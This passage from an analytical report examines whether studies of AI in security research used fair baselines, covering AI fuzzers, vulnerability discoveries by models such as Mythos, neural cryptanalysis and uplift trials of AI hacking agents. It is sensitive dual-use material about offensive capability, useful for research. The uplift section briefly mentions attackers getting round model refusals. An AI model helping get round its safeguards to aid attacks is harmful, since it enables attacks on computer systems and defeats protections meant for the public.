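Nicolae and colleagues argued from these results that earlier studies made this kind of AI fuzzer look too good by leaving out AFL++. On one program, AFL++ reached three times as many edges as AFL, so an AI tool could beat AFL comfortably and still do worse than AFL++, which anyone could download for free. The criticism is fairest to PreFuzz and MTFuzz, two successors to NEUZZ published after AFL++ had become a leading fuzzer. It is less fair to the original NEUZZ study, which predates the 2020 paper that introduced AFL++.

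Including AFL++ as a baseline is not enough if it is badly configured. The researchers who developed the statistical variant of AFL had compared it with NEUZZ and AFL++, and in their tests AFL++ did worse than the older AFL. Nicolae and colleagues traced this to the set-up. The test programs had been compiled for AFL, and they restarted for every input. The AFL++ manual recommends persistent mode, which keeps the program in memory between inputs, and adds that "all professional fuzzing uses this mode". When Nicolae and colleagues turned persistent mode off on four programs, AFL++ lost between 56 and 84 percent of its coverage, while AFL lost less than 10 percent on three of the four. A specialist would have known about this setting, so AFL++ was not a tuned baseline in the earlier comparison.

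### The rebuttal

In *When Revisiting is Wrong! Rebuttal*, NEUZZ's developers (She, Pei and colleagues, 2024) replied that Nicolae and colleagues had made the same kind of mistake when testing the AI tool. They reported three programming errors in the published code. A faulty patch left NEUZZ in the slow mode while the other fuzzers ran in persistent mode. A wrong function name crashed the neural network partway through, so NEUZZ stopped before its 24 hours were up. The scripts that gathered the results skipped one of the two folders where NEUZZ saves its inputs.

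Their other complaint was about the training data. NEUZZ is designed to learn from nearly identical inputs, which AFL produces when it starts from a single seed. Nicolae and colleagues started from several seeds, and the resulting files ranged in size from a few bytes to millions. According to the rebuttal, a small network could learn nothing useful from such a mixture. This would explain why Nicolae and colleagues found that the network predicted almost the same coverage for every input.

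After correcting these problems, NEUZZ's developers compared it with AFL on four programs, using five 24-hour runs per program. The table shows their results alongside those of the re-evaluation. Each figure is the number of edges a tool reached above or below AFL's total in the same study.

| Program | NEUZZ in the re-evaluation | NEUZZ in the rebuttal | AFL++ in the re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
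| bloaty | −12% | +10% | +10% |
| curl | −31% | +2% | +3% |
| freetype | −20% | +34% | +3% |
| libxml | 0% | +27% | +88% |

NEUZZ beat AFL on all four programs, which casts serious doubt on the earlier finding that it usually loses to AFL. But the new evidence is limited to four programs and five runs, compared with 23 programs and 30 runs for the earlier finding, and the developers themselves call it preliminary.

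The rebuttal does not answer the argument about AFL++, because its experiments did not include AFL++. The last column of the table is only a rough substitute for that comparison, since the two studies used different seeds and counted edges differently. It suggests that a properly run NEUZZ might roughly match AFL++ on two of these programs, beat it on freetype and lose clearly on libxml. Confirming this would require running both tools under the same conditions.

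The three programming errors were in the original NEUZZ, so the results for Neuzz++ also remain relevant. On 16 of the 23 programs, Neuzz++ added less than 0.5 percent to the edges that AFL++ reached, so it mostly explored the same code. But its network also learned from mixed inputs, which She and colleagues would presumably object to.

A fair test needs both a strong baseline and a competently run AI tool. Nicolae and colleagues knew how much AFL++ depends on its settings, but they seem to have overlooked faults in their own copy of NEUZZ. The rebuttal recommends asking a tool's original developers for help when it is hard to adapt, and notes that nobody had contacted NEUZZ's developers. Asking the developers of both tools to check the set-up would take little effort compared with 11 years of processor time.

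### Big Sleep and the AFL rerun

NEUZZ still worked like a fuzzer, by altering bytes and running the program. Language models can also read source code, suggest a possible flaw and write an input to test for it, so they could find flaws that fuzzers are unlikely to reach.

Google Project Zero (2024), a team of security researchers at Google, reported that an AI agent found a memory error in SQLite, a widely used database engine, that attackers could probably have exploited. The team developed the agent, Big Sleep, with Google DeepMind, and it used the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers gave the agent recent changes to SQLite and asked it to look for related flaws that remained in the code. SQLite's developers fixed the error before it reached an official release.

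Two fuzzing set-ups missed the error in SQLite because neither tested the code that contained it. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software, had covered SQLite for years, but the researchers found that it left out the component with the error. The other set-up used an older version of the code, which did not have the error. The AI's discovery therefore doesn't show that AI can find errors that fuzzing can't.

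The team then ran AFL on the version that Big Sleep had examined. AFL did not find the error in 150 hours of processor time, and it still missed the error when given relevant keywords. This test is much better evidence than the earlier fuzzing record, because AFL could at least reach the faulty code.

The test still did not give Big Sleep and AFL equal budgets, and Google did not publish how much computing Big Sleep used. AFL is also poorly suited to database commands, as the researchers acknowledged, because most random changes produce a command that SQLite rejects immediately. In 2024, they thought a fuzzer designed for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep, but models have improved greatly since then.

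The rerun also started from a flaw that Big Sleep had already found, so it could show that AFL missed that flaw but not whether AFL would have caught others that Big Sleep missed. A balanced test would give both tools the same unexamined code and count every flaw that either one found.

Reruns of conventional tools can also give misleading results. The lead developer of AFL++ tested whether fuzzing could have caught a flaw in the image library libwebp that OSS-Fuzz had missed. The first version of SRLabs' *Advanced fuzzing unmasks elusive vulnerabilities* reported that it could. The developer later discovered that the seeds had accidentally included a partly corrupted file, which gave the fuzzer a head start.

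In 2025, Big Sleep found another SQLite flaw. According to Google's *A summer of security*, the search began with information from the company's threat intelligence team, and attackers already knew about the flaw. Big Sleep helped defenders catch up, but people had found the flaw first. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) points out that Google has not disclosed how Big Sleep is built, so outsiders cannot easily run a fairer comparison.

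### What "fuzzed for years" means

Many reports of AI discoveries rely on a historical baseline, the record of earlier tools and people failing to find the flaw. This record can represent far more work than anyone could fund for an experiment. But nobody controlled that work, and outsiders often don't know how much of it involved the faulty code.

A program can be fuzzed for years without being thoroughly tested. GStreamer, a media framework used on many Linux computers, had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years when a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. Only two fuzzers were testing it, compared with 139 for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and they covered about 19 percent of its code. GitHub also reports that some projects in OSS-Fuzz get no fuzzing because they fail to build. An AI company could truthfully describe GStreamer as "fuzzed for seven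 years" even though most of its code had never been fuzzed.

Even for well-tested code, the historical record is a biased comparison. Developers repair the flaws that fuzzers find, so the remaining flaws are the ones fuzzers are bad at finding. Any different method then has an advantage, whether or not it uses AI. *A new breed of analyzers* (2025), by the lead developer of the data transfer tool curl, describes this pattern. Better compiler warnings caught many mistakes in curl, code analysers then found more, and fuzzing, added in the mid-2010s, turned up many problems nobody had suspected. AI tools later found mistakes that all the earlier methods had missed.

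The last tool used is also at a disadvantage, because the easy flaws that earlier tools found are already gone. A count of new discoveries therefore cannot rank two methods unless both start with the same version of the code.

The record is also incomplete because it contains only the flaws that people reported. In the SQLite case of 2025, for example, attackers may have found the flaw and kept it secret. This gap is serious for research on attackers, since the best human attackers have strong reasons not to publish what they find.

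### Anthropic's Mythos models

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that they gave the model a program and its source code, asked it to find a vulnerability, and let it work without further help. Outside specialists reviewed 198 of the model's vulnerability reports and gave 89 percent of them the same severity rating as the model had.

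One of the flaws was in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers have fuzzed intensively. It had been there for 16 years, and Carlini and colleagues write that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed it. FFmpeg's fuzzing record is a much stronger baseline than GStreamer's, but it is still historical, because the report includes no new fuzzing run on the version that Mythos examined.

The report does give costs, so an equal-budget test would be possible. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found several vulnerabilities. If an hour of processor time costs 5 cents, the same money would buy 200,000 hours of fuzzing, more than a thousand times as much as AFL had in the SQLite rerun. For a fair test, the budget would also have to cover a specialist to set up the fuzzers, which could use up much of the money.

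The report's main numerical comparison is with Anthropic's earlier models. On about 1,000 projects from OSS-Fuzz, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest categories, while Mythos Preview produced 595. Mythos also took full control of ten programs, which neither earlier model had done. These results are strong evidence of progress between models, but they don't measure the models' advantage over conventional tools. Because the projects are already set up for fuzzing, the researchers could fairly easily have run a fuzzer on the same budget for comparison.

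Anthropic has since developed newer versions and now offers Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved security teams (Anthropic, 2026). The April results are therefore a minimum for what current models can do.

### The test on curl

The curl project provides a better historical baseline than most because the same developers had maintained its conventional testing for years. They ran code analysers continuously, used the strictest compiler settings and fuzzed the code. They had also used several AI tools before someone with access to Mythos scanned the code for them in May 2026.

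*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), by curl's lead developer, describes a scan of about 178,000 lines of curl's code by the AI tool Mythos. The scan's report listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed, but curl's security team accepted only one, which it rated as low severity. The scan also found about 20 ordinary bugs. The developer concluded that Mythos was not much better than earlier AI tools, though those tools had already helped remove many of the easier flaws.

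Those earlier tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more of the bugs were vulnerabilities. The developer considers AI analysers "significantly better" at finding security flaws than any traditional analyser. This is one expert's opinion about one program, and the project did not compare the tools on equal budgets. But the developer ran both kinds of tool on the same code and was openly sceptical of the publicity around Mythos, which makes this some of the best evidence that AI finds flaws that well-run conventional tools miss.

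### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws with the help of an OpenAI model. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that AI had found the problem before attackers did. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) called the finding one of AI's most consequential security discoveries so far.

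The comparison here is again historical, and mostly with people. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that the researchers started from a two-year-old bug that had stumped human developers and produced working attacks in two weeks. The developers' failure is a weak expert baseline because people who maintain a language have other work to do and may never have tried to turn the bug into an attack.

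The researchers also brought a lot of knowledge to the work. Calif's *php2shell* (2026), an account by the security firm that found the flaws with OpenAI and the company Wiz, starts from a related PHP flaw that a human researcher discovered in 2004. Its author had studied that researcher's work for years. The result therefore shows what specialists can do with AI. Measuring the uplift would require other specialists with similar knowledge to spend the same two weeks on the same bug without a model. That experiment would provide little evidence about novices, who might not have known where to start.

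### Models and conventional tools side by side

Some researchers have run language models and current conventional tools on the same programs. *Semantic-Aware Fuzzing* (2025) used four openly available models to choose changes to inputs and found that none consistently beat the conventional tool AFL++ across the test programs. The result is already dated because the models had about 70 billion parameters or fewer and were far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

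A second design, which combined a language model with a fuzzer, did better. *Hybrid Fuzzing with LLM-Guided Input Mutation and Semantic Feedback* (2025) found a statistically significant improvement over AFL++ in ten runs on each program. The benefit depended on the program. On one that mostly performs calculations and reads little complex input, the AI-guided fuzzer improved coverage by less than 1 percent, and neither tool found a bug.

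Newer systems that combine AI with conventional fuzzing find many real flaws. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that direct a conventional fuzzer towards suspicious code. The system detected 36 of 40 known flaws in a benchmark. It also found 41 previously unknown flaws in 19 OSS-Fuzz projects, and the projects' maintainers have confirmed 26 of them. These totals don't show how many flaws the same fuzzer would have found without the agents. To measure that, researchers would need to run the fuzzer alone for as long and at the same cost.

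Other comparisons use static analysers, which look for flaws in source code without running it. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tested a language model and Semgrep, a popular analyser, on four website plugins with one known vulnerability each. The model identified three of the four, with a detection rate of up to 63 percent. Semgrep found none of the four, although it reported 19 other issues.

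The AI's apparent clear win was against Semgrep's free edition with ready-made rules, and the researchers acknowledge that custom rules might have found more. Semgrep matches patterns, so its results, like a password cracker's, depend heavily on who writes the rules. The test is a fair comparison for someone who runs Semgrep unchanged, but it doesn't measure how the model would compare with Semgrep using a specialist's rules. Four vulnerabilities are also too few for a general conclusion.

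*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) matches the two sides more carefully. It compares AI detectors and general coding agents with four analysers, including Semgrep and CodeQL, and limits the analysers to types of flaw that the AI detectors also covered, so that neither side loses points for missing flaws it was never meant to detect. This limit also excludes some of what AI might add. According to curl's lead developer, AI tools can notice when code contradicts its own comments or violates a communication protocol, problems that conventional analysers generally have no rules for.

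AI can also set up the conventional tools. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* reports that the security firm used OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber to build a custom fuzzing system for the compression library zlib in one day, work that once took skilled researchers weeks. Such help saves a specialist time and gives a novice a tuned fuzzer they could not have built alone. A study that only compares a model's own reading of the code with a fuzzer would miss this uplift. To measure it, researchers would have to compare novices who set up a fuzzer with AI to novices who do so without it.

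## Do AI attacks on encryption beat classical cryptanalysis?

Neural networks trained to attack encryption have beaten the classical methods that researchers first compared them with, but in two prominent cases cryptographers later nearly matched or beat the AI results with conventional methods. More recent results from general AI models are harder to measure. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had found weaknesses in cryptography now used on the internet, but they kept their methods secret.

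Cryptanalysis is the study of how to break encryption without the key. Researchers use AI for it in two ways, and each needs a different baseline. In the first, they train a neural network on data from a particular cipher, and the network carries out part of the attack. They can then compare the network with a classical attack on the same problem. In the second, a general model reasons about the mathematics until it finds a new attack, which ordinary software may then be able to carry out. Running an older attack beside the new one shows how much faster the new one is, but not whether human experts could have found it without AI. The main evidence on that question is what they failed to find in the past.

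### A neural network against the Speck cipher

A block cipher encrypts data in blocks of a fixed size by repeating a simple scrambling step, called a round. In 2013, the US National Security Agency published Speck, a family of block ciphers for small devices. The version with 32-bit blocks has 22 rounds. Cryptanalysts usually attack a reduced form with fewer rounds, because each extra round makes the cipher much harder to break.

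Gohr (2019), in *Using AI for Block Cipher Cryptanalysis*, presented neural-network distinguishers for this cipher. A distinguisher takes two encrypted blocks and classifies the original blocks as either differing in one particular way or unrelated. Random guessing is 50 percent accurate. An attacker can use a distinguisher to test guesses about part of the key, and according to the survey *SoK*, higher accuracy makes that search more effective.

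The classical baseline was a difference distribution table. It lists how likely each difference between two encrypted blocks is when the original blocks differ in the chosen way. Gohr calculated the whole table, so this was a thorough version of a standard method. In 2021, Benamira, Gerault and colleagues, in *A Deeper Look at Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis*, worked out what the networks had learned and built a conventional counterpart that uses no machine learning. The accuracies of all three were:

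| Rounds | Classical table | Neural network | Conventional counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.1% | 92.9% | 93.0% |
| 6 | 75.8% | 78.8% | 78.8% |
| 7 | 59.1% | 61.6% | 60.3% |
| 8 | 51.2% | 51.4% | not reported |

Benamira and colleagues argued that the original comparison was unfair. The table used only the difference between the two encrypted blocks, whereas the network received both blocks. When they trained new networks on the difference alone, accuracy fell to 90.6 percent for five rounds, 75.4 percent for six and 58.3 percent for seven. Each figure is slightly below the table's, so the original networks' lead came from information that the baseline did not use.

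The researchers traced that information to patterns in the blocks one and two rounds before encryption finished. Their conventional distinguisher looks for the same patterns. It used 10 million example pairs, as many as the network had trained on, and by their estimate needed slightly less computation than the network. On five rounds, it gave the same answer as the network for 97.6 percent of pairs. They say its accuracy closely matches the network's, which is true for five and six rounds. For seven rounds, it closed only about half of the accuracy gap between the table and the network.

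Cryptanalysts had studied Speck for six years without building a distinguisher as accurate as the network, and Benamira and colleagues learned how to build one by studying the network. An attacker in 2019 would therefore have gained an advantage from AI that a later attacker could get almost entirely from conventional software.

Gohr also used the networks in a key-recovery attack on 11 rounds of Speck. Benamira and colleagues report that it needed about 256 times less computation than the best earlier attack, and slightly more data. They did not build a key-recovery attack around their own distinguisher, so their study doesn't show how much of that reduction a conventional attack could match. Other cryptographers have since extended neural attacks to 13 rounds, nine fewer than the full cipher uses.

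The advantage also depends on the cipher. Benamira and colleagues repeated the comparison on three rounds of a miniature version of AES, the most widely used encryption standard. With the same number of training pairs, a classical table reached 62.3 percent accuracy and the neural network reached 61.0 percent. On a somewhat larger version, the networks learned nothing significant.

### Machine-learned attacks on learning with errors

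Several post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, depend on a problem called learning with errors. The user picks a secret list of numbers, s, and publishes a large table of random numbers, A, together with

b = A·s + e (mod q)

where e is a list of small random errors and "mod q" means keeping only the remainder after division by q. An attacker knows A and b and has to find s. Without the errors, school algebra would be enough. With them, cryptographers believe the problem is hard even for a quantum computer. The US standards agency NIST standardised Kyber, an encryption system based on this problem, in 2024. The problem also protects homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it.

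Most classical attacks turn the problem into a search for unusually short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. *SALSA* (Wenger, 2022) introduced an attack that trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict b from A. If the network learns to do this even moderately well, the attacker can work out the secret from its predictions. The first version solved only very easy cases, with secrets of up to 128 numbers and at most four of them nonzero, according to *SALSA PICANTE* (2023).

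*Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* (Wenger, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) compares an improved SALSA with three other attacks. The first is the standard lattice attack. The second, Cool&Cruel, prepares its data in the same way as SALSA but then uses brute-force guessing and simple statistics instead of a neural network. The third is a classical "meet-in-the-middle" attack, which uses large amounts of memory to save time. It only detects whether b contains a secret, which is easier than recovering the secret.

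With Kyber's settings but much simpler secrets, SALSA and Cool&Cruel took 28 to 36 hours to recover secrets with 9 to 11 nonzero numbers. The standard lattice attack recovered none in more than 1,100 hours. The meet-in-the-middle attack solved an easier problem in under an hour for secrets with up to four nonzero numbers, but memory limited it to simple cases. Wenger and colleagues had 750 gigabytes of memory per machine and estimated that some harder cases would need 28 terabytes.

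Cool&Cruel did best overall and contains no neural network, so these results don't show as large a win for AI over the standard attack as they seem to. *TAPAS* (2025), a later collection of training data for this problem, nevertheless classes SALSA and Cool&Cruel as the two existing AI attacks and uses them as its baseline. Beating that baseline would show progress over earlier attacks of this kind, but those attacks may still be slower than the best classical ones.

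### What cryptographers objected to

One objection is that, with Kyber's settings, the attacks in the benchmark recovered only secrets with 11 or fewer nonzero numbers. A secret in the smallest version of Kyber has 512 numbers, of which about 352 are nonzero on average. Wenger and colleagues were open about this and intended others to raise the number gradually, but a result on such sparse secrets is almost no evidence about the security of Kyber itself. Karenin, Kirshanova and colleagues state in *Cool + Cruel = Dual, and New Benchmarks for Sparse LWE* (Eurocrypt 2026) that these cases do not threaten existing systems. They add that the cases come close to some efficient forms of homomorphic encryption, for which researchers have proposed much longer secrets with only 22 or 24 nonzero numbers.

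The other objection is that the standard classical attack doesn't exploit the fact that nearly all the numbers are zero. Cryptographers had published versions that do, one in 2001 and another, called Guess + Verify, in 2019. Wenger and colleagues considered only attacks that had open-source code, had already worked on problems of substantial size and fitted into their machines' memory. Pulles and Vié explain in *Accelerating the Primal Hybrid Attack against Sparse LWE using GPUs* that a widely used estimation tool had predicted that attacks such as Guess + Verify would solve these cases with modest resources, but nobody had released an efficient open-source version.

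The benchmark therefore used a classical attack that was available to download, although cryptographers knew of better ones in theory. This is a fair baseline for an attacker who only runs existing software, but a weak one for a state agency that can write its own. *Fast Slicer for Batch-CVP* (Karenin, Kirshanova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the plain lattice attack still held the practical records for learning with errors in general, so the choice was reasonable except for secrets this sparse.

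For the 2026 paper, the cryptographers implemented Guess + Verify and ran it on the benchmark's first Kyber problem, with 11 nonzero numbers. Karenin and colleagues compare the results as follows:

| | Cool&Cruel | Guess + Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets recovered | 2 of 10 | 5 of 6 |
| Time | at least 28.1 hours | at most 6 hours |
| Processor cores | 161 | 96 |
| Graphics cards | 256 | 1 |

The single graphics card was a newer and faster model, but not 256 times faster. Guess + Verify also recovered a secret with 12 nonzero numbers within 36.4 hours. The number of runs is small, and when the researchers ran Cool&Cruel and a simpler classical attack on one machine, the results were close. In one of those tests, the classical attack succeeded 10 times out of 10 and Cool&Cruel 8 times, in similar time. More broadly, Pulles and Vié found that Guess + Verify succeeded more often than Cool&Cruel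 on almost all of the benchmark's problems and used much less hardware.

Neither group reran SALSA on these problems, but Cool&Cruel had already beaten it in the original benchmark. Before that, in a short 2023 conference talk mentioned by Pulles and Vié, cryptographers showed that a plain meet-in-the-middle attack beat *SALSA VERDE* (2023), the third version of SALSA, on one of its own test problems.

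Karenin and colleagues also proved that Cool&Cruel is a form of a classical attack published in 2017. SALSA trains on the same kind of preprocessed data, and they think its network implicitly learns a similar attack. If they are right, SALSA, like the Speck networks, relies on a kind of weakness that conventional methods can also exploit. However, the Speck networks led cryptanalysts to an improvement, while the classical attacks that overtook SALSA predated it.

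### The findings of December 2026

General models can contribute to cryptanalysis without being part of the finished attack. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had told the US government and did not consider the findings an immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

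Two days earlier, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had confirmed the discovery that the NSA attributed to AI companies. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse: the "discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". Whitehouse said it concerned algorithms now in use, but would not name them or say whether an attack would require a quantum computer. He saw no immediate threat and did not expect that criminals could exploit the discovery.

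In unrelated work that week, Anthropic also published papers about a theoretical quantum attack on the post-quantum standards. *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the NCSC does not consider the attack a threat to those standards. Cryptographers can compare this attack with the best earlier one because the papers are public, but they cannot do the same for the withheld findings.

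### Decades of cryptanalysis as a baseline

For the withheld findings, the only baseline is historical, as it was for many software flaws. This baseline is stronger for cryptography than for most software because experts deliberately try to break important algorithms and gain recognition when they succeed. A new, valid weakness in a widely used algorithm therefore shows that researchers with AI found something that experts who publish their work had missed. The NCSC's confirmation strengthens this evidence because the agency is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence service, so it probably knows of some secret cryptanalysis. But other countries' intelligence agencies may have found the same weakness and kept it secret.

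Two companies made their discoveries separately, so a single lucky find is unlikely to explain them. They have not said whether they found the same weakness.

Without the algorithms' names, outsiders cannot tell how strong the record is, because cryptographers have attacked the most important algorithms for decades but have given others in use far less attention. Outsiders also cannot tell how much the findings would help an attacker. An attack that reduced the work of breaking a cipher from 2^128 steps to 2^100 would be 268 million times faster, but no existing computer could come close to carrying it out.

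Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the joint statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic catastrophe is imminent. That conclusion depends on assurances from the companies and governments, since nobody else can measure the attacks. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reported that the companies and the US government had coordinated their announcements after a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets. The companies say they consulted the government on what to disclose, so the lack of detail is not evidence that the weaknesses are minor.

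As with the PHP flaws, the record does not show how much the AI contributed compared with the specialists using it. The statement omits how much the companies' researchers guided the models, how many attempts failed and how much computing the work took.

The companies could answer some of these questions without revealing their methods. They could publish how much faster the new attacks are than the best earlier ones, and how much expert time and computing each discovery required. A government agency that knows the details could also ask cryptographers with security clearance, who have not seen the findings, to attack the same algorithms for the same length of time without AI.

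## Are AI agents that break into computers compared with the right tools and people?

AI agents can now break into realistic computer networks on their own, but researchers have rarely compared them with what a capable attacker would otherwise use. The first widely reported comparison was with conventional tools that could not do the task at all. Most later studies used people, a better baseline, but gave the people between one and ten hours, while professional tests of a network's security usually take one or two weeks.

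### The scanners that scored zero

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, tested whether AI could exploit known vulnerabilities (turn them into working attacks). They chose 15 vulnerabilities. Developers had already disclosed most of them, but some users might not yet have fixed them. The agent combined GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with a web browser, a search engine, a command line and other tools. It also received a description of each vulnerability. It exploited 13 of the 15, or 87 percent. Nine other language models and two conventional tools, ZAP and Metasploit, exploited none.

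Fang and colleagues got the 87 percent figure by counting a flaw as exploited if any of five attempts worked. Individual attempts succeeded 40 percent of the time.

The conventional tools' score of zero is a very weak baseline. Fang and colleagues used both tools as scanners, which look for flaws, and acknowledged that such scanners cannot exploit flaws on their own. They also could not run the scanners on several of the 15 flaws, which were in software that the scanners cannot examine, such as Python packages. Because the scanners could not have scored above zero, GPT-4 would have beaten both by exploiting a single flaw.

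The agent also knew which flaw to attack, whereas a scanner has to search for one. When Fang and colleagues withheld the descriptions, the agent identified the right flaw in 5 of the 15 cases and exploited only one. This is the fairer comparison with a scanner, but the difference between one success and none in 15 cases is too small to mean much.

A person with modest skills, the same descriptions, a search engine and conventional tools would have been a more informative baseline. Metasploit is built to let such a person pick a ready-made attack from its collection. Fang and colleagues tested no people but estimated that an expert charging $50 an hour would need 30 minutes per flaw, at a cost of $25. The agent cost $8.80 per successful attack. If published attack code let the expert finish in 10 minutes, the expert would cost $8.33 per flaw, slightly less than the agent.

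### Could the agent have copied its attacks?

Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, found published attack code for 11 of the 15 flaws. Most of it was only a few lines long, and the US government's vulnerability database linked to it. The agent could search the web, so Rohlf argued that it had probably found these attacks rather than worked them out. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 only a flaw's official description, the model failed because the description left out a detail that the published attacks contained. Rohlf warned against confusing "things AI can do with things we can only do with AI".

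This criticism is persuasive but does not prove that the agent copied anything. The agent exploited 13 flaws, and Rohlf had found no public attack for at least two of them. Logs of the agent's searches would show whether it copied attacks, but Fang and colleagues did not publish its outputs or code, and they withheld the prompts at OpenAI's request. They could have repeated the test with web search turned off.

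Even if Rohlf is right, the agent might have helped some attackers. Someone who can find and run a published attack would have gained little except time, but someone who can't do either might have gained a lot. The study had no human baseline that could distinguish these cases.

Fang and colleagues appear not to have replied to Rohlf directly. Several of them later worked on a paper about teams of AI agents. According to its abstract, which Schneier reproduced in *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*, such teams can exploit flaws that the agents do not know about in advance. This answers part of the objection, because an agent cannot look up a flaw by name if nobody has told it the name. But attack code for a flaw unknown to the agent may still have been published online.

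The dispute is now mostly of historical interest. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for the Firefox web browser, and the model built working attacks for eight of them without human help. A model is less likely to know of a published attack when the patch is recent. As a human baseline, Anthropic cites a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took at least a month to exploit. That figure measures elapsed time rather than hours worked, so it probably overstates the labour that AI saves.

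Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that two 2026 models, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, can consistently take over a realistic simulation of a company's network.

### Trials with human attackers

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports an early uplift trial that Meta researchers ran for Llama 3, a model that anyone can download. They recruited 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in attacking computer systems and half with technical jobs but no security expertise. Each person spent an hour on a simulated break-in without a language model, then an hour on a different break-in with Llama 3. Participants had internet access throughout (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024), so the baseline was the internet alone, which is sensible for a novice.

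With Llama 3, novices completed 22 percent more phases of the attack and took about nine minutes less per phase. Experts completed 6 percent fewer phases. Neither change was statistically significant, and no novice finished either break-in.

Everyone worked without the model first, so practice could have made Llama 3 look more useful than it was. Other factors could have had the opposite effect. Some participants were short of time in the second hour, and some hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers. The second break-in may also have been slightly harder. Meta could have separated these effects from the model's by having half the participants start with Llama 3.

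Wan and colleagues called the uplift negligible but acknowledged that the trial could detect only large effects. A 22 percent improvement for novices could be due to chance or a real benefit that 31 people were too few to confirm.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) commissioned a stronger trial from RAND. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 157 people to work with or without AI. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and used leading 2025 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants attempted three complete, multi-step attacks.

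Most of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Novices gained most on the first questions, which Aguirre and colleagues interpret as help with getting started. Almost everyone failed the harder attacks with or without AI, so only a very large uplift could have been detected on them (a floor effect).

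The trial was still too small to estimate uplift precisely for a single skill level. If novices made up half the participants, each group had about 39 of them, and the margin of error on the 18-point difference would be around 20 points either way. That range includes both no uplift and a rise of about 38 points in novices' completion rate.

Half of the people with AI access encountered refusals, and 40 percent of those had to ask at least three more times. The trial therefore tested models with their safeguards on, which is realistic for a novice with an ordinary account but understates the uplift for an attacker who knows how to get round the safeguards. In their summary, Aguirre and colleagues say only that the control groups had no AI, so it is unclear whether those participants had a search engine, conventional hacking tools or both.

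Newer models soon made these results obsolete. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), the RAND team gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can run commands on a computer, with the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, while the earlier participants had been given eight hours. Solving all the challenges cost less than $20 in total. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people intervened only slightly, to deal with programs that had stopped responding.

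The earlier participants provide a much better baseline than a scanner because they attempted the same challenges. Some details still favoured the agent. In one case, a model built on another model's progress on the target, which saved time and money. The targets also had no defenders. RAND's researchers operated the agent themselves, so their conclusion that anyone able to install Claude Code could do the same is an inference, though a plausible one. A trial with novices would test it directly.

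The results of an uplift trial can be out of date by the time they are published. Participants finished in January, and RAND published the results on May 28. Models available in April could already complete attacks that nearly all participants had failed to complete.

Two academic studies from early 2026 examined how people use AI in capture-the-flag contests, where participants break into practice systems to find hidden text. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) analysed 2,299 messages to an AI assistant at a live contest. Experts wrote more technical requests and got better results, while novices' poor requests led to errors. This suggests that chatbots may help novices least, even though they need the most help, but an agent that needs little direction could remove that disadvantage.

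*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compared one novice using an AI agent with people who had entered a national contest. The comparison indicates how close the novice came to the contestants' level, but not how much of the progress was due to AI, since the novice would also have improved with practice.

Amazon evaluated its Nova Premier model with automated tests and studies involving human experts. For the automated tests, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) compares the model's score on 40 capture-the-flag challenges with that of its predecessor, Nova Pro. This comparison measures progress between models rather than how much the model helps an attacker.

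### Professional testers on a live network

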